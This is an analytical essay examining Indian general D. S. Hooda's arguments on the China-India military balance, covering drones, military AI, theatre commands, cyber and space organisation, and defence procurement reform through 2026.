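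Hooda argues that new technology could help China get past these barriers. He names hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre past defences), unmanned systems, electronic warfare, quantum technology and the manipulation of perceptions. If China believed it had a decisive edge, it might be tempted to use force for a quick victory or to keep taking small pieces of territory. Or it might stay in the "grey zone" short of open war, making limited incursions and using cyberattacks and disinformation that India could not easily trace.

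Some analysts think India starts from a stronger position than this suggests. *Airpower Across the Himalayas* (Bhatia 2013), which Hooda cites on the problem of high airfields, concluded that the Indian Air Force was "more than able to hold its own" against a larger opponent. Harvard's Belfer Center found that Indian strategists had come to believe China held the advantage along the disputed border, and judged that this belief "may be mistaken". If it is, China would need a larger technological lead than Hooda implies to overturn the balance.

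However, Bhatia is a retired Indian air marshal writing in 2013, and the Harvard study came out before the 2020 crisis. Since then, the PLA has rapidly built runways, hardened aircraft shelters and underground facilities in Tibet, while India's fighter force has shrunk. The mountains also protect India better against a large invasion than against small advances, and they did not stop the incursions of 2020.

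India's position at sea looks stronger for now. Hooda thought in 2023 that China could not seriously challenge the Indian Navy in the Indian Ocean, because it lacked air cover there, good communications, defences against submarines and a clear picture of what other ships were doing. But CNAS (2019), an American think tank that he cites, had already warned that India's superiority was "at risk of slipping away". Tarapore expects a serious Chinese challenge within the next decade. He also says India has approved few major new naval platforms since 2020, apparently because it has spent so much on reinforcing the land border. A standoff in Ladakh can therefore weaken India at sea even without any new Chinese technology.

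### Does technology remove the barriers?

Hooda's examples are naval, and he does not explain how most of the technologies on his list would overcome a mountain range. In December 2019 China reportedly sent underwater drones into the Indian Ocean to collect data that could help it detect submarines. In 2022 it launched the *Zhu Hai Yun*, a partly autonomous ship that can reportedly launch, recover and coordinate up to 50 unmanned craft. Both address weaknesses he had identified in the Chinese navy.

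On land, the clearest case is the missile attack on Indian airfields in his 2020 scenario. Drones are a more doubtful case because they can carry less in thin air and cannot hold a ridge. Tarapore expects a conflict in the high Himalayas to depend mainly on ground forces controlling rugged terrain.

That favours India less than it might seem to. The Indian Army estimates that Chinese troops who have withdrawn to garrisons 100 to 150 kilometres from the LAC could return within two to three hours. Their roads and bases let them reinforce much faster than India can. Hooda made much the same point in 2021, when he wrote that construction on both sides had "already flattened the Himalayan geography". China had just opened a 435-kilometre railway from Lhasa to Nyingchi, near Arunachal Pradesh, while India was at least a decade from having an all-weather route to Ladakh. India's protection is eroding,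 as Hooda says, but on land, construction has probably eroded it more so far than any of the technologies in his 2023 brief.

### Would a stronger China be more likely to attack?

The step in Hooda's argument with the least evidence is his claim that greater capability makes China more confident. He cites *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which claimed that India was "not militarily capable" of fighting China and would suffer worse losses than in 1962. He concedes that some of this may be meant for domestic readers. The *PLA Daily* writers who worry about poisoned data and accidental wars sound less confident, and they are at least as good a guide to Chinese military thinking.

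Hooda expects a limited war that would be, in his word, "pedagogic", meant to teach India a lesson. If it failed, India would learn the opposite of what China intended. Chinese leaders would therefore need to be confident that new and largely untested systems would work the first time, and a wide lead on paper may not be enough to persuade them.

The record since 2016 does not show whether the technology gap makes conflict more likely. The spending gap widened over a decade that included both the 2020 crisis and the 2024 patrolling agreement. Lalwani reported in early 2026 that India had seen no progress towards the further steps it wants before it withdraws its reinforcements, and there were new face-offs in Arunachal Pradesh later that year. These events fit Hooda's prediction of limited pressure along the line, but they also resemble the standoffs of 1986 and 2013, when the gap was narrower.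 Hooda offers no evidence that China acted more boldly where its technical advantage had grown, which would be needed to show that technology was responsible.

### Two claims about AI

Hooda also claims that the PLA will be more likely to use force once AI and autonomous systems reduce the casualties involved.

India's own conduct partly supports this. In May 2025, India responded to a terrorist attack by striking nine sites in Pakistan with missiles, guided bombs and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they dive onto a target. Tarapore points out that Indian pilots did not have to cross the border, whereas in 2019 Pakistan shot down and captured one who did. The new weapons gave India's leaders choices they lacked in 2001–02, when their main option was to threaten a large war.

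But India had also sent soldiers across the line in Kashmir in 2016, so risk to its own people had not ruled out force before. In 2025, the range and precision of the weapons mattered most, and these do not require much AI. Machines would reduce losses only for the side that used them. If Chinese drones attacked an Indian post, Indian soldiers would still die, and the government would face pressure to retaliate. China would have to take that risk into account. Hooda's claim is more convincing for reconnaissance or harassment by drones than for an attack on a manned position.

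Second, Hooda claims that AI systems controlling autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis quickly. For example, if a Chinese drone strayed over the LAC, an Indian system might classify it as an attack and fire. If a Chinese system then fired back automatically, both sides could be exchanging fire before a commander had worked out that the first drone had strayed by accident. Hooda adds that hypersonic missiles would further shorten the time for decisions, and that deepfakes and propaganda would make it harder for each government to know what the other intended or would not tolerate.

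The mechanism is plausible, but Hooda gives no case in which it has happened. The conflict of May 2025 went from strikes on terrorist sites to attacks on major air bases within four days with people making the decisions, so fast escalation evidently does not require AI. The particular danger of AI is escalation that neither government chose. How likely this is depends on how much authority the two armies give their machines, and Chinese officers disagree on that question.

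### Technology for the weaker side

In the 2023 brief, Hooda also makes a good argument against pessimism by listing several ways the same technologies can strengthen deterrence. AI can pick out troop movements in surveillance data and warn commanders early, which would address the surprise that he considered one of India's worst failures in 2020. Drones cost less than traditional aircraft, so a weaker state can afford a useful number of them. Cyber operations do not need a large arms industry.

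Some of this should favour India as the defender. The PLA would have to cross difficult ground and win quickly, while India would mainly have to see the attack coming and slow it down. India can also make simpler systems, and its army has built 819 drones in its own workshops. But China can use cheap technology too, and has a far larger industry to produce it. Tarapore also warns India against learning too much from its four days of fighting Pakistan, because defenders can counter drones more easily than artillery and the PLA is a much more capable opponent.

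Hooda thinks the outcome depends on whether one side's adoption of technology shifts the military balance significantly. He stresses that adopting a technology takes money, organisation and a plan for using it in war, as well as the technology itself. India could therefore spend far less than China overall and still deter it, if its forces learned to use the few systems that would do most to deny the PLA a quick victory.

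## What does Hooda want India to do, and how much of it has happened?

Hooda wants India to counter China's advantages in missiles, cyber operations, electronic warfare and space rather than match the PLA weapon for weapon. He would fund the technologies for this with savings from a smaller army and fewer traditional weapons. By late 2026, India had written much of this into its plans but had carried out far less.

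The savings matter because Hooda did not expect the defence budget to grow much. In 2020 he questioned whether India should pay to complete the Mountain Strike Corps while it lacked more essential capabilities. But in 2020 and in his 2021 paper, he did not estimate how many soldiers the army could do without or how much money reducing their number would save.

### Fewer soldiers, moved faster

In 2021 Hooda argued that adding soldiers along the LAC was "not a winning strategy", because the PLA can gather troops on the Tibetan plateau and outnumber the defenders at any point it picks. He would rather India fly reinforcements to wherever the attack comes. He wants the army to replace its large mountain divisions, which he compares to those of the Second World War, with smaller units that have better surveillance and more firepower. He also wants the air force to buy many more helicopters.

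The obvious objection to cutting troops is that technology cannot replace soldiers in holding a ridge. In 2020 the PLA gained ground by putting troops on it, and India got its best bargaining position by sending soldiers up the Kailash heights. Hooda does not propose emptying the mountain posts, so the disagreement is over how many troops to cut.

Hooda's own war scenario complicates his call for a smaller army, because China's first strikes would hit the airfields, roads and bridges that reinforcements need. Helicopters could still fly, but they carry less in thin air. India would therefore need protected airfields and missile defences before it cut many soldiers. Hooda asks for both the cuts and the defences but does not say which should come first.

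So far India has kept its reinforcements at the border, and missile defence is still mostly a plan. According to The Tribune, India has tested a system and intends to expand it under *Defence Forces Vision 2047*, a defence ministry roadmap.

### From punishment to denial

In 2021 Hooda expected denial along the LAC to become "increasingly difficult", so he wanted India to also threaten China at sea, in space, in cyberspace and with missiles. In 2020 he had asked for conventional ballistic missiles and suggested reorganising the Strategic Forces Command to handle them. That command manages India's nuclear weapons, so China might not know whether a missile launched by the command carried a nuclear or conventional warhead, a risk Hooda did not discuss.

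By his May 2023 brief for the Delhi Policy Group, Hooda was giving priority to technologies for denial, meant to make China's forces less effective and leave its leaders unsure how a war would end.

Others had argued for denial from the start. Tarapore (2020) wrote in *The Army in Indian Military Strategy* that the army's doctrine left India with a choice between doing nothing and risking wars it could not win. A corps designed to invade Tibet is of little use when the PLA takes a few kilometres of pasture, because invading would be out of proportion to the loss. The events of 2020 support this, since the PLA moved even though India had a partly formed strike corps and a strong position on China's sea routes. Denial only requires India to make the land grab fail, which is one reason the Lowy Institute study preferred it.

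Hooda argued in 2021 that denial alone would not be enough against a stronger China, but that the prospect of a wider war might deter it. The first claim is stronger than the second. China has many more missiles than India, and Hooda himself counted more than 350 Chinese satellites, so a war that spread to missiles and space could hurt India more than China. India has the advantage at sea, but it has mostly faced Chinese pressure short of war, and Hooda conceded that the navy's role against such pressure needed "deep thought".

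The two positions are compatible. Even in 2021 Hooda wanted to contest the PLA strongly at the LAC, and some weapons serve both purposes. A missile that cuts the railway to Tibet, for example, punishes China and delays its troops. By 2023 he had changed the order of priority, but he did not explain why. The later order better suits a country with limited money, provided new technology can make up for the growing imbalance that worried him in 2021.

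### Theatre commands

India runs its forces through 17 single-service commands, seven each for the army and air force and three for the navy. Their boundaries follow old administrative lines, so a war with China could involve several commands with no single officer in charge, according to Business Standard's *Where's the theatre-command plan headed?* (2026). A theatre command would put all the forces in a region under one commander.

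Hooda supports the change but wanted the three services to agree first on how they would fight together. He thought a joint strategy would settle much of the argument about structure. He also warned against starting with the easiest mergers, because doing so would look like progress but leave important gaps.

Hooda wanted two theatre commands for the border with China because he doubted that one headquarters could control a battle along the whole Line of Actual Control with the communications and surveillance networks India had in 2020. The current plan has only one for that border, a Northern command based in Lucknow. A Western command in Jaipur would face Pakistan, and a Maritime command in Thiruvananthapuram would cover both coasts. The service chiefs would recruit, train and equip the forces but would no longer run operations.

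A single northern commander could move reserves between Ladakh and Arunachal Pradesh without negotiating with a colleague, as the head of China's Western Theatre Command can on the other side of the border. Whether Hooda's objection still holds depends on how much the networks have improved. In May 2026 the then Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), General Anil Chauhan, said a Joint Operations Centre would be ready by the end of the month, according to RNA Media's *India’s CDS Says Joint Operations Centre by Month-End* (2026). The centre should help, but forces at the front would still need radios and sensors.

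The plan would also create an awkward new boundary in Ladakh, where Indian troops face both China and Pakistan. The Western command's area would begin at the Siachen glacier, so two commands would share the region.

The air force has been the hardest service to persuade, because it has few fighters and does not want to lock them into separate regions. In October 2026 its then chief, A. P. Singh, said the air force did not see the reform as a way to divide fighters permanently, and asked for it to be phased in (The Hitavada's *IAF fully committed to jointness, integration* (2026)). His successor, Ashutosh Dixit, said in November that all three services were "on board" and had only a few details left to settle (Webindia123's *Theatre Commands are operational imperative, not administrative requirement* (2026)).

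The new CDS, General N. S. Raja Subramani, went further and said that "everything has been resolved", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Theatre Commands an Operational Imperative* (2026). But the Cabinet Committee on Security, which must approve the plan, had not done so by 24 October (Rediff's *Theatre Commands* (2026)), and in mid-November the generals still spoke of the commands as yet to come. India created the post of CDS in 2019, and its first holder made theatre commands his main project, but seven years later India has only a detailed plan for them.

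### Cyber, space and electronic warfare

In 2020 Hooda wanted India to turn its Defence Cyber Agency into a full command that could attack as well as defend. By 2023 he was suggesting one joint command for cyber, space, electronic and information warfare. The PLA would use these together against India's networks, and a single Indian command could plan for a combined attack.

The services had asked for cyber and space commands, but the government gave them smaller agencies. The cyber body was still an agency, and struggling to grow, when NatStrat, an Indian research centre, described its problems. It had helped produce a joint cyber doctrine in August 2025, and each service had an emergency response team. Some advocates want a command with up to 5,000 specialists.

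For space, Chauhan announced in May 2026 that the existing agency would become a larger Defence Geospatial Agency. *AI Driven EW for India* (Shaw, 2026) was still recommending a joint command for electronic warfare in February.

The *Vision 2047* roadmap would create a Space Command, a Cyber Command and a Cognitive Warfare Action Force, according to the Delhi Policy Group's commentary, *Defence Forces Vision 2047*. That would give cyber and space the status Hooda wanted but keep them separate, much as China has done since it broke up the Strategic Support Force. Separate commands could still work if a theatre commander could call on all of them. The roadmap's first phase runs to 2030 and its last to 2047, so India may not have these organisations for years.

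### Who chooses the technology?

Hooda also proposed a Futures Directorate under the CDS. One branch would look for emerging technologies and plan how to bring them into service, and the other would work out how to fight with them. He thinks the second task matters as much as the first, because a drone or jammer is of little use to a force that doesn't know how to use it. India does not appear to have created such a body, though the cyber doctrine fills part of that role for cyber operations.

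In 2023 Hooda argued that DRDO, the state military research body, should pass simpler research to outside firms and concentrate on a few advanced technologies. It had 52 laboratories and about 25,000 staff, and running costs took almost half its budget. In 2021 he had found anti-riot helmets, a toothache remedy and cattle development among the products on its website and called them "a complete waste of resources".

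India shows some signs of moving in that direction. A DRDO director general told the defence publication Janes that Indian industry had matured enough for the organisation to shift its focus away from developing military systems (Majumdar, in *India advances military space ambitions through indigenous electronics development*). But he runs only its electronics and communications division, and a change of focus does not by itself make the organisation smaller.

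### Why data comes before algorithms

In 2021 Hooda wrote that adopting AI and autonomous systems "only requires a mindset change" in the services and DRDO. He had dropped this view by February 2023, when his Delhi Policy Group brief, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Indian Military*, warned against treating AI as plug-and-play equipment. ThePrint's *What India's military commentators don't get about drones* makes the same criticism of Panag, who had argued that advanced drones could have stopped the Chinese incursions.

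Hooda argues that data from a desert is not relevant to an algorithm for high altitude. A machine-learning model finds patterns in the examples it was trained on. If the army trained one to spot vehicles in pictures of the Rajasthan desert, the model might rely on how a truck looks against sand. In the snow, rock and deep shadow of Ladakh, it could miss trucks or label boulders as trucks. India can buy or adapt a good image-recognition model from a private company, but it has to collect most of the pictures of the LAC itself.

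Much of the data India already had was hard to use. Each service kept its own, and some of it was in forms that machines could not read. Hooda therefore proposed a Directorate of Artificial Intelligence in the joint headquarters that supports the CDS, with three sections:

- The policy section would decide which AI technologies the military could adopt in a reasonable time and stop the services from paying for the same thing twice.
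- The data section would gather information from drones, satellites and ground sensors into central stores, and connect the services' separate networks so that others could use it.
- The acquisition section would approve expensive projects and write faster buying rules, because ordinary procurement is too slow for software.

He also wanted AI specialists to stay in their posts longer than the usual military tenure. He wanted units near the front to have enough computing power to process data there, since the PLA would try to cut their links to the rear.

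India already had two defence AI bodies when Hooda wrote. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, gives guidance and is supposed to meet twice a year. The Defence AI Project Agency sets standards and funds projects. Hooda thought both were reasonable but too far from the people who would use the technology. In July 2022 the defence minister had launched 75 AI products at a single event, but the armed services still could not easily share data.

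*Vision 2047* includes a Data Force, which suggests that the ministry accepts Hooda's diagnosis. There is no clear sign that India has set up the directorate Hooda proposed, and outside analysts, including Joshi (2026) in *AI in Modern Warfare*, are still asking for the services to integrate their efforts. Joshi also wants India to close its AI gaps selectively, an approach similar to Hooda's.

### Ethics and delay

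Hooda wanted strict ethical guidelines for military AI, but he did not want them to "unduly" delay its adoption and let India fall behind. Three months later he warned that autonomous systems could escalate a crisis without anyone intending it, especially if they lacked strict fail-safes. Fail-safes take time to design and test, and an officer who believed China was ahead would be tempted to see that time as undue delay.

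Hooda recognised that commanders may not trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. But he added that making AI explainable could make it less effective, since it would never have beaten the champions of chess and Go by playing like a human. The comparison is too favourable to military AI. Unlike a chess program, which has complete information and fixed rules, a system monitoring the LAC would have partial information, some of it planted by the PLA, and its mistakes could kill people.

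The conflict would shrink if India set different rules for different uses. Software that predicts when a truck engine will fail can go into service quickly, because a mechanic can check the result. A weapon that can fire without a human decision should wait for much more testing, even if China fields one first. Hooda did not settle how much autonomy to allow, and left that question for further debate within the military.

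Serving officers have since put more emphasis on controlling AI. In March 2026 Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal called for "meaningful human control" as the forces adopted AI across many areas (RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026)). *PLA Daily* also calls for humans to make the final decision. Neither army has yet had to apply that principle in a fast-moving border crisis.

### What Hooda learned from Ukraine

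By 2024 Hooda was more interested in what the state could buy than in what it could develop. Hooda (2024) described how Ukraine had fought a larger enemy with commercial products, including small attack drones that cost as little as $500. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, but the number of Ukrainian companies making them had grown from seven to around 200. SpaceX supplied more than 30,000 Starlink satellite terminals in the first 15 months of the war. Software from the American company Palantir combined satellite images, drone video and ground reports to help commanders choose targets.

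India's defence procurement system could not move at that speed. The military often waited three to eight years between approving a purchase and receiving the first system, and another three to five years for the rest. A start-up could run out of money in that time, and its product could become outdated. State-owned companies made almost 80% of India's defence output. The government's main scheme for start-ups, iDEX, had led to purchases worth about $240 million in six years.

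Hooda wanted iDEX to search for useful commercial products as well as fund prototypes. He also wanted to reduce the influence of the two state-owned companies that helped found it, since they could compete with the start-ups. He took two ideas from the United States, a state-funded venture capital fund with professional managers and a type of contract that avoids normal procurement rules. He credited this type of contract with getting mine-resistant vehicles to American troops in 90 days instead of the usual 18 to 24 months.

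These are sensible proposals, but Hooda drew too broad a conclusion from the war in Ukraine when he wrote that an agile system led by private companies outperforms a state-led one. Russia was slow to adopt small drones, as he said, yet by his own figures it had gone from making no military quadcopters to making 100,000 a month. Ukraine also had help from American technology giants, which he acknowledged India could not count on. One of the commercial drones he described, the Mavic, is Chinese. If wars now favour the country with the strongest commercial drone industry, that is a problem for India as well as an opportunity.

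India has many defence firms to draw on. The defence secretary counted about 17,000 small companies and start-ups in the sector in October 2026. It is less clear whether the ministry now buys from them any faster.

### Drones

In a 2025 Tribune column, *Drones are changing war and India must catch up*, Hooda argued that handing drones to existing units would waste much of their value. Ukraine had raised more than 60 specialised drone strike units in 2023, and he wanted similar units in all three Indian services, along with more troops for jamming and shooting down enemy drones. Because drones can find and hit a target within minutes, soldiers have to spread out and hide, and local commanders have to make more decisions themselves.

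He also saw long-range drones as a substitute for the conventional missiles India lacks. Russia made 8,484 long-range strikes on Ukraine between September and December 2024, more than 90% of them with attack drones. A Shahed, the Iranian design that Russia used most, costs about $35,000, while a Russian ballistic missile costs around $1 million. An army could buy 28 Shaheds for the price of one missile and accept losing most of them.

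The saving would probably be smaller against China. Shaheds are slow, they would have to cross very high ground, and the PLA has placed air defences around its Tibetan bases. Their warheads are also smaller than a ballistic missile's, so they would do less damage to a runway. They could still serve denial as well as punishment by forcing the PLA to use up expensive interceptors and perhaps by destroying fuel stores or aircraft parked in the open.

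After the four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, Hooda told DW that the new attention to drones was encouraging, but that India still needed a strategy for which types to buy, how to use them alongside crewed aircraft and how to build enough of them. India wants to be a leader in integrating drones into its forces by 2030, according to Small Wars Journal's *How is India Integrating Drones in its War-Fighting?* (2026), and *Vision 2047* includes a Drone Force. India has moved faster on drones than on any other part of Hooda's programme, partly because the army can build simple ones in its own workshops without waiting for a new command or a cabinet decision.
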